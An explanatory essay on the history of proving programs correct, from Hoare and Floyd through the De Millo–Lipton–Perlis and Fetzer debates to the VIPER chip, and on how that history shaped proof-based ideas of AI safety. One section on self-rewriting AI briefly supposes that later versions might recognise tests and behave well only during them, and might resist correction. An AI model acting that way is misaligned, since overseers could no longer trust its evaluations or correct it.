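# The rise and retreat of proof-based visions of AI safety

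## What it means to prove that a program is correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program, or a model of it, does what it is supposed to do. Computer scientists worked out the basic method in the late 1960s and have argued ever since about how much such proofs are worth. From about 2000, a small online community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an artificial intelligence able to improve itself would be safe only if people had first proved important facts about it. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and spent years on the mathematics. By the early 2020s most AI safety researchers were running experiments on trained models instead, and MIRI later turned to public advocacy.

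The older dispute, about ordinary software, produced two famous critiques. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that nobody would read and discuss proofs of programs the way mathematicians read and discuss theorems. James Fetzer argued in 1988 that no proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do. Both this dispute and the later one about AI concern whether people can use a proof to learn that a machine will behave as they want.

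### Ordinary proofs and formal proofs

An ordinary mathematical proof is an argument that a mathematician writes for other mathematicians. It leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in, and trust in the proof grows as readers work through the rest. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2) was 129 pages long and took months to check.

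A formal proof is written in a logical language, with steps so small that a machine can check each one. In September 2026 Anthropic published a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by its AI model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines. The formal proof is longer than Andrew Wiles's original proof partly because it has to include every earlier result that is not already in a library of formal proofs, while Wiles could cite those results.

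A proof checker, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), accepts a formal proof only if every step follows the rules, regardless of how the proof was found. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that software that searches for proofs can be large and faulty, because the small core of the checker, its kernel, rejects invalid results. Kernels can be small. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, mentions one team's special-purpose checker, which had fewer than 2,700 lines of code.

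No checker can establish that a theorem is the one somebody intended to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean compiles the definition anyway. This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A misstated theorem that happens to be true is worse, because it can be proved. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for cryptography, writes that such a proof "passes the kernel while establishing nothing".

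Proving a program correct means proving that it meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program is supposed to do. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean, including the checker, the model of the hardware and any assumptions along the way. "Trusted" here means that people rely on it, which can be a mistake. In July 2026 the proof assistant Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, because of a bug in its proof-checking kernel. An outdated version of a second, independent checker accepted it too (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, and colleagues had a fix out one hour after the bug report. People have found such bugs in many proof assistants (Paulson, 2026, *Why is it all in the kernel?*).

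### A three-line program

Two papers set the pattern for proofs about programs. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a logical statement to each connection in a program's flowchart and showed how to prove that every statement holds whenever the program reaches it. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), did the same for program text. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction:

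```
r := x;  q := 0
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;  q := 1 + q
```

The sign `:=` means "give the variable on the left this value". If x = 17 and y = 5, then r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q counts 0, 1, 2, 3. The loop stops when r reaches 2, because 2 is smaller than 5, and the answer is 3 with remainder 2.

The specification has a precondition, which must be true before the program starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it finishes. Here the precondition is only that all the variables are non-negative whole numbers. The postcondition is that r < y and x = r + y × q. Hoare writes P {Q} R for the claim that if P is true before program Q runs, R will be true when Q finishes.

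The loop is the awkward part, since it may go round three times or three billion. The way through is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and true again after every pass. For this program it is x = r + y × q. In the run above, 17 equals 17 + 5 × 0, then 12 + 5 × 1, then 7 + 5 × 2, then 2 + 5 × 3. The general proof goes like this:

1. After the first line, r equals x and q equals 0. So r + y × q = x + y × 0 = x, and the invariant holds.
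2. Suppose the invariant holds and the program enters the loop, so that y ≤ r. The pass replaces r with r − y and q with 1 + q. The right-hand side becomes (r − y) + y × (1 + q) = (r − y) + y + y × q = r + y × q, which is still x. The test y ≤ r matters here, because it keeps r − y from going negative.
3. The loop can end only when y ≤ r is false, which means r < y. The invariant still holds at that point. Together these two facts are the postcondition.

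Hoare's formal version takes twelve lines, each justified by an axiom, a lemma or a rule, and Hoare admits that it is "excessively tedious". In his 1989 draft *The very idea of program verification*, the AI pioneer John McCarthy recalls that researchers assumed from the beginning that such proofs would be too long and dull to check by hand, and always planned for computers to check them.

The proof covers every pair of non-negative whole numbers, whereas a test run on 17 and 5 checks only that pair. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) uses logicians' terms for this difference, saying that testing makes "exists" claims and formal verification makes "forall" claims. Keles adds that a mistake in any of the parts people must trust can invalidate the whole "forall" claim.

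### What the proof leaves out

If y is 0, the test 0 ≤ r always succeeds and subtracting 0 leaves r unchanged, so the program runs forever. Hoare's theorem is still true, because the notation covers only runs that finish. A single test, such as dividing 17 by 0, can therefore reveal within seconds a problem that a correct proof does not cover.

We can prove that a program stops by finding a quantity that shrinks at every step and cannot shrink forever. Floyd gives the general method, and Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the idea to a 1949 talk by Alan Turing. In the division program, r is such a quantity if y is at least 1. A better specification therefore adds the precondition y > 0 and requires the program to stop.

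The specification has a stranger flaw, which is that a program can satisfy it by changing the divisor. One such program keeps the first line of the original and replaces the loop with `y := r + 1`. Starting from 17 and 5, it ends with r = 17, q = 0 and y = 18. The postcondition holds because 17 is less than 18 and 17 = 17 + 18 × 0. No sensible programmer would write this, but an automatic search for the simplest program that satisfies the specification might well find it. Hoare knew that the postcondition was necessary but "not sufficient" for correctness.

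Both cases are examples of the specification gap, the difference between the specification and what people want. For division, the gap is easy to close because people know exactly what they want. The specification only has to add that y is positive, that the program stops, and that x and y keep their starting values.

The model gap is the difference between the mathematical model a proof is about and the physical system that runs. Suppose that after the second pass a memory fault flips one bit of r and turns 7 into 3. The loop stops at once with q = 2 and r = 3, and 5 × 2 + 3 is 13 rather than 17. The proof is still valid, but the machine has given a wrong answer. Hoare expected engineers to narrow this gap by verifying the compiler and the hardware circuits too, until confidence was "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". McCarthy was a little warier and listed five places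 where a verified program could still go wrong: the machine, the manual describing it, the compiler, the proof checker and the specification.

The same limits apply to current work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described Claude's proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover particular entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, running on models of a processor and Linux.

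Both gaps are much wider in an example from McCarthy's draft, a program that controls landings at an airport. One specification, which concerns only the program's inputs, outputs and internal data, is that it clears an aeroplane to land only after the previous one has left the runway. This can be proved or disproved mathematically from the program's text and the rules of the programming language. The other specification is that the aeroplanes land safely, which also depends on working sensors, pilots who obey instructions and the absence of aircraft outside the system. McCarthy argued that safe landing can be proved within a mathematical theory of pilots and aeroplanes, which would make program verification another branch of applied mathematics. That seems fair for airports, since engineers know a lot about how aircraft behave, but it is less reassuring for programs whose surroundings nobody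 has a good theory of.

### Why testing seemed too weak for a self-rewriting AI

An AI that rewrites its own code keeps changing after engineers test it, unlike ordinary software, which stays the same between testing and sale. Engineers might test version 1 thoroughly, but people would end up using version 1,000, which was written by version 999.

Small risks also add up. Suppose each rewrite has a one-in-a-thousand chance of damaging the AI's goals, and nothing ever repairs the damage. The chance that the goals survive a thousand rewrites is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37 per cent. Testing is a poor way to rule out a risk that small, because an engineer would need roughly 3,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, and would have to repeat them for every version. Later versions might also recognise a test and behave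 well for its duration, which researchers now call evaluation awareness. And if one bad version were capable enough to resist correction, nobody could fix it afterwards. Yudkowsky and others concluded that each rewrite needed a proof.

The 37 per cent figure assumes that errors cannot be undone. It does not apply if a developer can halt the system and restore an earlier version, though whether anyone could do that to a very capable AI is a separate question. A proof also does not remove every risk from a rewrite. It rules out errors only relative to a specification and a model, and an AI can preserve a bad specification through a thousand versions.

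### Three visions of proof

People who spoke of "provably safe AI" had at least three different things in mind.

The most ambitious is a proof of good behaviour, which would show that an AI will act well in the world. It resembles McCarthy's safe landing example but isn't limited to an airport. It would require a precise definition of acting well and a mathematical model of everything the AI might affect. Yudkowsky's term Friendly AI, for a very capable AI whose goals are reliably good for people, easily suggests a proof of this kind.

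A proof of safe self-modification is narrower. It would show that each change an AI makes to its own code preserves its goals. The loop here is the AI repeatedly rewriting itself, and the invariant is that its goals stay the same. A proof that any single pass preserves the invariant covers any number of passes, which is the kind of guarantee the 37 per cent calculation showed to be necessary. Such a proof would not establish that the original goals were good. It also requires the AI to reason about a successor that itself relies on proofs, which raises long-standing problems in logic.

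The most modest vision treats proof as a research tool. Researchers prove theorems about simple models to understand a problem rather than to certify a system, so nobody has to build anything that matches the model. The danger is that a theorem can be correct and still have no bearing on the AI systems that companies go on to build.

Critics and defenders often argued about different visions without noticing. The objection that nobody can define good behaviour in a logical language is a serious problem for a proof of good behaviour, but it barely applies to goal preservation. A defender who replies that the theorems were only meant to clarify the problem also has a reasonable position, but no longer offers any assurance that a particular AI is safe.

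### Timeline, 1967–2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1967 | Floyd publishes a method for proving programs correct with assertions on a flowchart |
| 1969 | Hoare publishes axioms and rules for proofs about program text |
| 1979 | De Millo, Lipton and Perlis publish their critique of program verification |
| 1988 | Fetzer argues that proofs cannot guarantee the behaviour of physical machines |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and others found the Singularity Institute |
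| 2003 | Jürgen Schmidhuber proposes the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving the change useful |
| 2009 | A team in Australia announces a correctness proof for the operating-system kernel seL4 |
| 2011 | Researchers testing C compilers report bugs in unverified parts of the verified compiler CompCert |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI |
| 2016 | Researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities publish an agenda for practical safety research on machine learning |
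| 2017 | Researchers at Stanford present Reluplex, a tool for proving properties of small neural networks |
| 2020 | MIRI announces a move away from the research directions it began in 2017 |
| January 2024 | MIRI puts policy and public communication ahead of technical research |
| May 2024 | David Dalrymple and colleagues set out the "guaranteed safe AI" approach |
| July 2026 | Lean's kernel accepts a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture |
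| September 2026 | Anthropic publishes Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |
| October 2026 | Anthropic publishes Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries |

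## De Millo, Lipton and Perlis against program verification

In January 1977, Richard De Millo of Georgia Tech and Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis of Yale presented *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* at a programming-languages conference in Los Angeles. They argued that program verification was "bound to fail in its primary purpose", which was to make people much more confident in software. Perlis had won the first Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, so the criticism came from within the field. The better-known version, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), appeared under the same title that May in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a large society for computer scientists. In November the magazine printed ten pages of letters, *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, many from delighted readers.

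The 1977 version ended quite hopefully. It suggested that reusable designs and more readable proofs might yet bring verification the kind of scrutiny that mathematics gets, but most of that hope was gone from the 1979 version.

Advocates of verification promised a lot in those years, and some wanted proof to replace debugging. The designers of Euclid, a programming language made for verification, expected every Euclid program to be verified, so they made no special provision for run-time errors. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who favoured verification, thought the critics had picked on its most naive supporters, but in a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979) he admitted that there were "unfortunately, quite a few" of them.

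Some of the money for verification came from the US military. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace the military's interest in computer security to the time-sharing systems of the 1960s, in which many people used one machine, and follow its connections with formal verification. According to *Mechanical Proofs About Computer Programs*, the sponsors of the Gypsy verification system included the Defense Department's Computer Security Center, the Navy and the National Science Foundation. The critics' paper had similar backers, the Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation, and many of its ideas came out of a 1976 Defense Department conference.

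### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis start their main argument from mathematics. They cite Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians publish about 200,000 theorems a year. Mathematicians ignore most of these theorems, and some published proofs are wrong. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

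A proof that survives has usually been examined and used by many people. Its author explains it to colleagues at a blackboard and, if they are interested, writes it up for referees and then for a wider audience. Readers restate the proof, generalise the theorem, use it to prove other things and connect it with other fields, and any of this may reveal a mistake. In 1964 very few logicians understood forcing, Paul Cohen's new technique in set theory. Others then recast it in more familiar terms and found new uses for it, and by 1976 graduate students were routinely learning it.

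Nobody does any of this for a proof about a program. Even a small program can need dozens of pages of proof, with no idea in them that a reader could use elsewhere. The argument then runs:

1. Mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians have read, taught, reused and repaired its proof.
2. Proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody will do this for them.
3. So proofs about programs cannot create the same confidence.

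The first step is a good description of how mathematicians worked in the 1970s, though one of the paper's own stories fits it poorly. An American and a Japanese team announced contradictory results about the same object in topology. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then sided with the Americans, and the Japanese team withdrew to reconsider. De Millo and colleagues reported in 1977 that one of the Americans was so unsettled that he gave up mathematics. Highly motivated experts had failed to find an error in a long calculation, and finding such errors is the sort of thing a proof checker is good at.

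Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of proving programs correct, attacked the second step in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*, a furious reply to the 1977 version. Dijkstra agreed that mathematicians need to communicate and that long formal proofs are unconvincing, but called the critics' imagined 300-line program with a 20,000-line proof a caricature. People who worked on verification were looking for short, elegant proofs and discussed them with each other all the time.

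W. D. Maurer, who taught verification at George Washington University, gave an example in a letter of November 1979. A colleague could not work out why a sorting program always stops. The program sorts 100 numbers by comparing neighbours. If the number at position I is no larger than the next one, the program moves forward one place. Otherwise it swaps the two and moves back one place, or forward if it is already at the start. Because the value of I can go up or down, it can't be the steadily shrinking quantity needed to prove that the program stops.

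Maurer had left and driven about a mile down the interstate when he thought of the answer. Let U be the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order. The quantity 2U − I + 99 is never negative, because I is at most 99 whenever the program compares two numbers. If there is no swap, I rises by 1 and the quantity falls by 1. A swap lowers U by 1, which takes 2 off the quantity, and the step back adds 1, so the quantity again falls by 1. A swap at the start of the list lowers it by 3. The program therefore has to stop. Maurer turned round and rushed back to tell the colleague, though De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had said nobody would do that with a verification.

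De Millo, Lipton and Perlis replied that this proved their point. Maurer could enjoy thinking about the sorting program because it was short, clean and interesting. Probably no one would drive back for a report writer in an accounting package, and there is far more software of that kind. So the second step is false of neat algorithms but roughly true of most programs that people pay for. The conclusion still does not follow unless human readers are the only way to establish trust in a proof.

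### Whether a machine can replace the readers

Maurer compared verifiers with compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a machine can run. People once did this translation by hand, but by 1979 programmers trusted compilers to do it and did not read the output.

*Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) distinguishes two purposes of a proof, to explain why a statement is true and to certify that it is. One text used to serve both purposes, but a machine can now certify a statement while people look for the explanation. Lipton has continued to emphasize explanation. In *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019), he points out that mathematicians have published more than two hundred proofs of Gauss's law of quadratic reciprocity, which they would hardly have done if a proof were only a check. Mathematicians want ideas they can use again,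 but someone who relies on a payroll program mostly needs the certificate, although a programmer who later has to change the program would be glad of an explanation too.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had considered using machines for proofs in 1979 and thought it hopeless. They cited Albert Meyer's result that, for certain simple mathematical theories, a computer able to decide the truth of every formula up to a thousand bits long would have to fill the observable universe. They also quoted an estimate that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures would run to 2,000 pages, even if it took set theory and elementary analysis for granted.

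Neither fact is a strong objection to verification. Meyer's result is about deciding every formula, whereas a verifier only has to handle the programs people write, and programmers can help by supplying the loop invariants. Maurer compared the objection to never trying to prove that a program stops because no method works for every program. Two thousand pages is a lot for a person to check but very little for a computer. Maurer estimated that a 1979 machine could check all 1,907 pages of formulas in *Principia Mathematica*, an early attempt to derive mathematics from logic, in under two hours (assuming 35 lines to a page, 100,000 instructions to a line and a million instructions a second). Thirty years later, Asperti and colleagues cited machine-checked proofs of the four-colour theorem and other major results, each 30,000 to 75,000 lines long.

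De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also predicted in 1979 that no program of realistic size would ever get the message "VERIFIED". The prediction proved wrong in the 2000s, when researchers verified compilers and operating-system kernels.

Harvey Abramson of the University of British Columbia raised a harder problem in another of the letters. If we run a verifier on its own code and it prints "Verified", why should anyone believe it? A faulty verifier might well approve itself. The problem has no purely formal solution, so in practice people rely on a social one. Thousands of proofs depend on the same small kernel, which gives people good reason to read, attack and repair it, as they did after the Lean bug of July 2026. The readers whom De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought essential do exist, but they read the checker instead of every proof. People still have to read the specification too.

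### How much depends on the comparison with mathematics

De Millo and colleagues thought that verifiers had misunderstood how programming resembles mathematics. They set out two ways of matching the terms:

| Mathematics | Programming, in the view they attributed to verifiers | Programming, in their own view |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Program | Specification |
| Proof | Verification | Program |
| The full formal proof that mathematicians imagine but never write | (no counterpart) | Verification |

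Asperti and colleagues doubted that any verifier had held the first view. They pointed out that the second was already guiding research under the name of the Curry–Howard correspondence. There, a specification is a type, meaning a description of what a program takes in and gives back, and a proof is itself a program. Checking the proof is therefore type checking, a mechanical job that compilers do routinely. So the critics' preferred analogy, made exact, supports leaving the dull work of verification to machines.

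The case for verification does not need an analogy. In one of the published letters, Lamport argued that whether a theorem follows from its axioms cannot be decided by a vote. His main complaint was that the ACM's rules for publishing algorithms, printed in the same issue as the paper, covered indentation and comments but did not require any argument that the algorithm worked.

The critics' alternative to verification was testing. Lipton (2022), in *Discussion About Proving—Again*, recalls that he and De Millo were also working on random testing and mutation testing, in which programmers plant small errors in a program to see whether the tests catch them. In their reply to the letters, the critics said there was no objective evidence that verification worked as well as even ad hoc testing. This was a fair challenge in 1979, and a good answer came only about thirty years later, from systematic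 tests of a verified compiler.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's other three arguments, about size, change and specifications, concern software and do not depend on whether mathematicians discuss their work with each other.

### From small algorithms to large systems

By 1979 researchers had proved small, famous algorithms correct, such as one for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. They expected to prove large systems correct by combining the proofs of their parts.

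De Millo and colleagues denied that large systems are just collections of algorithms and small programs. By one estimate they cited, user interfaces and error messages made up more than half the code in any real production system. Much of the rest, they said, was patches and glue. They argued that verifying small programs would not scale up to verifying large systems, any more than looking after a sleeping child for an hour scales up to raising a family of ten.

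Maurer answered that verifiers already knew how to combine proofs. A program with a main part and n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs. Each subroutine has its own precondition and postcondition, and the proof of the main part uses only these, not the subroutine's code. Maurer admitted that this worked best when a subroutine receives copies of its data and returns results. When two parts of a program can alter the same data, one may break an assumption the other relies on, and the separate proofs then no longer show that the whole program is correct.

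Building a large proof from smaller ones deals with a system's size, if the system is designed with clean boundaries between its parts. It helps less with messy details such as error messages. Logic doesn't rule out a proof about an error message, but it is hard to say what the proof should establish beyond the fact that the message appears when it should. The critics were right that proving programs for greatest common divisors correct told people little about billing systems. They went too far in saying that there was "no reason to believe" a large proof could ever be the sum of small ones.

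### Programs that keep changing

Programmers know that changing one line can wreck a large system. De Millo and colleagues inferred that a proof of one program may not hold for another that differs by even a single line. Someone who spent two or three years verifying a system might find that it had changed in the meantime, making the proof worthless.

This is the weakest of the four arguments as they stated it. A careless change can make a correct program incorrect, and then no proof of it should succeed. But as Maurer pointed out, after a careful change the old proof of every unchanged subroutine still holds. Suppose a payroll program uses Hoare's division loop, and somebody replaces the loop with a faster one. The new loop needs a new proof, but the rest of the program does not, provided the precondition and postcondition of division stay the same. If the company decides that division should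 round up, however, the postcondition changes, and someone has to recheck every part of the program that divides.

So the effort depends on whether the code changes or the specification does. For business software it was often the specification. In another letter, Richard Hill of the market-research company A.C. Nielsen cited a survey by Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins of 69 data-processing organisations, which on average spent 48 per cent of their staff time maintaining and enhancing programs. Of that time, 17 per cent went on emergency fixes and routine debugging and 40 per cent on enhancements that users had asked for, or about 8 and 19 per cent of all staff time. The survey measured hours, not the damage that bugs did, so it can't show how much a proof would have been worth, but it does show that what users wanted from these programs kept changing.

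A self-rewriting AI that kept its goals fixed would be in the opposite position, where old proofs are most useful.

The price of proofs was a separate obstacle. Maurer offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000 and agreed that this made no commercial sense. For decades afterwards, bugs in most systems were still expected to cost less than the proofs that would remove them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs, but thought that AI coding assistants were about to change this.

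### Specifications that are long and faulty

The argument about the specification gap has held up best. Somebody has to turn informal requirements into a formal specification, and no proof covers that step. De Millo and colleagues thought this was self-evident and were "distressed to learn" that it was controversial.

Maurer conceded almost at once that nobody can prove that a specification is what the users wanted. He added that most verifiers, himself included, had long believed otherwise, but that this view had been obsolete "for at least two years". That would be since about 1977, the year of the conference paper.

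Real specifications are also enormous. The payroll of the French national railway had more than 3,000 rates of pay, including one for going uphill and another for going downhill. Joshua Turner, who worked for an insurance company, concluded in a letter that a machine-readable specification is another program, about as long as the one being verified and as likely to contain mistakes, so a verifier can only show that two programs agree.

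This matters less when the specification is much shorter than the program. "The output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input" specifies sorting in one line, which a person can check far more easily than the code of a fast sorting program. A proof that the program meets this specification is therefore strong evidence that it sorts correctly. For the railway payroll, both the specification and the program would be mostly a table of rates. Someone who misread a rate would probably copy the mistake into both, and the proof would succeed despite the error.

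De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also worried that a proof is worth something only if people write the program and the specification independently, whereas in real projects they adjust each to fit the other. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote the specification or when, but a programmer whose proof keeps failing can weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. In the division example, deleting the requirement that y keeps its starting value would be enough. The resulting theorem would be true but the program could be useless, so somebody has to reread the specification after every change.

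One of the paper's examples doesn't work. Reverse Cuthill–McKee is an algorithm that rearranges large systems of equations so that solving them takes less computation. Programmers had used it for years before anyone proved that it was better than the ordinary version. De Millo and colleagues said that the lack of a proof had made every program containing the algorithm unverifiable. But the missing proof was only about which version was better, and a program can be correct without being the fastest available.

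De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had a stronger argument about overconfidence. A programmer who sees the word "VERIFIED" may remove safeguards that seem unnecessary, which makes any failure worse. They called this the Titanic effect and cited Euclid's missing error handling as evidence. Maurer replied that a good verifier would print every assumption along with the verdict. This helps only if people read the assumptions. He also compared the remaining bugs to a union working to rule, since the program would do exactly what the specification said, such as posting a cheque for $0.00 if the specification didn't forbid it.

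In business software, users usually find specification errors. Hill reported that they notice these errors very quickly and complain, and that programmers then fix them, often at great expense.

The argument resumed in 2010, when Vardi, the editor of *Communications of the ACM*, wrote in *More Debate, Please!* that the 1979 paper had persuaded many computer scientists that formal verification was futile. With thirty years' hindsight, he wrote, the paper looked "rather misguided". His main evidence was model checking, an automatic verification method whose inventors had won the 2007 Turing Award. De Millo and Lipton replied in *Too Much Debate?*, standing by two predictions. The first, that "human-written proofs of real systems would not work", was much narrower than the position of the 1979 paper, whose abstract had dismissed formal verifications "no matter how obtained". The second was that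 formally specifying real systems would remain impossibly difficult, and they asked where the specifications were for Windows 7 and for thousands of iPhone apps. Nobody had written them, but a useful proof can require much less than a full specification. For example, proving that one app cannot read another app's files does not require specifying everything else that either app does.

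## Fetzer's argument and the VIPER chip

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis objected that nobody would read proofs about programs. In September 1988, the same magazine published *Program Verification* by James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota in Duluth. Fetzer argued that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing what programs will do "is not even a theoretical possibility", an objection that would hold even if people read the proofs.

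Fetzer's main target was the opening of Hoare's 1969 paper. Hoare had called programming an exact science and claimed that people could in principle work out every consequence of running a program from its text, by deduction alone. Fetzer's argument against this has four steps:

1. An algorithm is an abstract object, and people can prove things about abstract objects with certainty.
2. A running program is a physical cause. It consists of electrical states in a machine, and these make other things happen.
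3. People can learn what a physical system does only from experience, and experience never makes them certain.
4. So no proof can guarantee how a program will perform when a machine runs it.

Fetzer thought verifiers had missed this because they used "program" for both the abstract object and the physical one. The difference between the two is the model gap.

Fetzer distinguished absolute from relative verification. An absolute verification relies only on axioms and definitions, so it is conclusive, but it applies only to abstract objects. A relative verification also relies on claims about the physical world, such as that a chip's adding circuit really adds, and it is only as certain as those claims. The logician Jon Barwise, who tried to mediate the dispute, quotes Fetzer as allowing "only inconclusive relative verifications" for physical things (Barwise, 1989, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer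 System Correctness*).

A proof checker can address the 1979 critics' worry about human readers by doing the reading itself, but it can't address Fetzer's worry about physical faults, such as a bad memory chip. Fetzer also thought that De Millo and colleagues had misunderstood mathematics. In Fetzer's view, most published proofs are only sketches of formal proofs, and mathematicians discuss them to find out whether anyone could fill in the missing steps.

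### An angry correspondence

In March 1989 the magazine published a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, in which ten computer scientists called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and criticised the editors for printing it (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). Their main complaint was that Fetzer had attacked a claim nobody made, since verifiers did not promise an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware. They also wrote that he had cited almost none of the technical literature. In his reply, Fetzer called them "The Gang of Ten" and compared their attitude to that of religious zealots. Peter Denning, the editor in chief, stood by the article and pointed out that four well-known computer scientists had reviewed it and that Fetzer had revised it four times.

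The ten also accused Fetzer of a factual mistake for saying that programs in assembly language (instructions very close to the machine's own) do not lend themselves to verification. Fetzer admitted that the sentence might be literally false, but had based it on software for cruise missiles that can reprogram themselves on the way to the target. Verifying such software would require showing that each new program was correct while the missile was constructing it, and Fetzer invited the ten to go along on a flight and demonstrate how. Yudkowsky and MIRI later hoped for an AI that would do roughly this by proving each rewrite of its own code safe before making it.

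Fetzer may have been attacking a claim that nobody had made. Charlie Martin of Duke University, who argued with him on the internet discussion network Usenet, thought Fetzer's point was about as well known as the fact that ice melts. Martin found two textbooks that had stated the limits of program verification years earlier. Berg and colleagues wrote in 1982 that there was no "bottom line" at which anyone could show that running a program was guaranteed to give the right result. Donald Good, who later signed the letter of the ten, wrote in 1985 that the mathematical approach "offers no absolutes".

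But Martin also reported that Hoare had written that a program with a proof no longer needs tests, a claim Martin called folly. Even Hoare's 1969 paper is inconsistent, since it opens by calling programming an exact science and later allows for unreliable electronics. Careful authors knew the limits of verification, but some of the field's most famous sentences don't mention them. In *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position* (1990), Fetzer said that his earlier article had attacked only Hoare's position and that verification was acceptable as a branch of applied mathematics. Many readers had understandably missed this, because the article's abstract is about program verification in general and doesn't mention Hoare.

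### How much of the argument survives

Some verifiers replied that the gap between the mathematics and the machine was tiny. Barwise reports that Bevier, Smith and Young argued that if we describe a computer down to its logic gates (the small circuits that combine ones and zeros), each gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that Fetzer's objection hardly matters. They wanted accurate predictions and did not need certainty.

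Barwise thought they were giving up on mathematics too quickly. Every use of mathematics in the physical world, even calculating the area of a field, involves a model, and there is usually no way to prove that the model fits. Barwise called the mistake of treating the model as the thing itself the Fallacy of Identification. Barwise also thought that models of computers were better than most, because people build computers and understand how they work. This is a good reply for computers, but it depends on having a good model. Critics later raised Fetzer's objection against provably safe AI, where the model would have to cover much more than a computer.

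McCarthy compared Fetzer's article to one arguing that aeroplanes were toys because, thirty years after the Wright brothers, they still couldn't cross the Atlantic. The comparison fails because Fetzer's argument was about what is possible in principle and did not depend on slow progress.

Peter Ladkin, a professor in Bielefeld, offered a refutation a few lines long (Ladkin, 2019, *Fetzer*). Suppose a program's specification is true whatever happens, such as "the program prints 3 or it does not". Every real program on every real machine meets it, and the proof takes one step, so verification is possible. This does refute the claim that nobody can prove anything about a running program. However, even an object that can't compute meets this specification. To prove that a machine meets a specification it could fail, we need to know something about the machine. Ladkin's more useful criticism is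 that Fetzer left specifications out of the argument, although they determine how much we need to know.

Fetzer's conclusion is true, but it rules out only certainty, which testing does not provide either, since a computer that passed every test yesterday may break today. Computer-checked mathematics has the same weakness. In a review of *Mechanizing Proof*, a history by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, Groce mentions an early computer-aided proof of the four-colour theorem that failed when a second run of the program gave a different result, perhaps because of a hardware fault. If physical uncertainty made proofs about programs worthless, computer-checked theorems would be worthless too. In practice, people run the check again, preferably on another machine.

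According to the computer scientist J Strother Moore, a proof shows that if the gates behave as modelled, the system behaves as specified. Fetzer joked that this would be welcome news to sports car manufacturers, and Martin replied that the equivalent claim about a car engine was a tautology. Moore's claim is substantial, and it is false of most computers, since a design mistake can make a system give wrong answers even when every gate works perfectly. McCarthy wrote that people would be much better off if computer failures were usually caused by machine faults.

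So Fetzer was right that Hoare could not do without tests, because only experience can show whether the gates behave as modelled. Anyone who calls a system "verified" should therefore say which model the proof is about. The people who sold VIPER, a British microprocessor, did not do this.

### Four descriptions of one chip

VIPER stands for Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability. John Cullyer, Clive Pygott and John Kershaw designed it in the 1980s at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern, for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. Cullyer complained in *Hardware integrity* that manufacturers documented ordinary microprocessors imprecisely and changed their behaviour while they were on sale. VIPER was deliberately simple, with few instructions, and it stopped if it detected an error. MacKenzie recalls in *Knowing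 Machines* that people greeted it as a triumph for British computer science in a field dominated by American hardware.

The designers described the chip at four levels, each more detailed than the one before. The top level specifies the effect of each instruction on the memory and the registers (the chip's small internal stores). The major-state level divides an instruction into phases, such as fetching it and reading from memory. The block level describes subsystems, such as the arithmetic unit, and the signals between them. The gate level shows the individual logic gates.

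A complete proof would show that the gate-level design carries out the instructions as the top level describes them. Fetzer's argument does not rule out such a proof, because the design and the top-level description are both abstract objects. Only the last step, from the gate-level design to a piece of silicon, is beyond proof.

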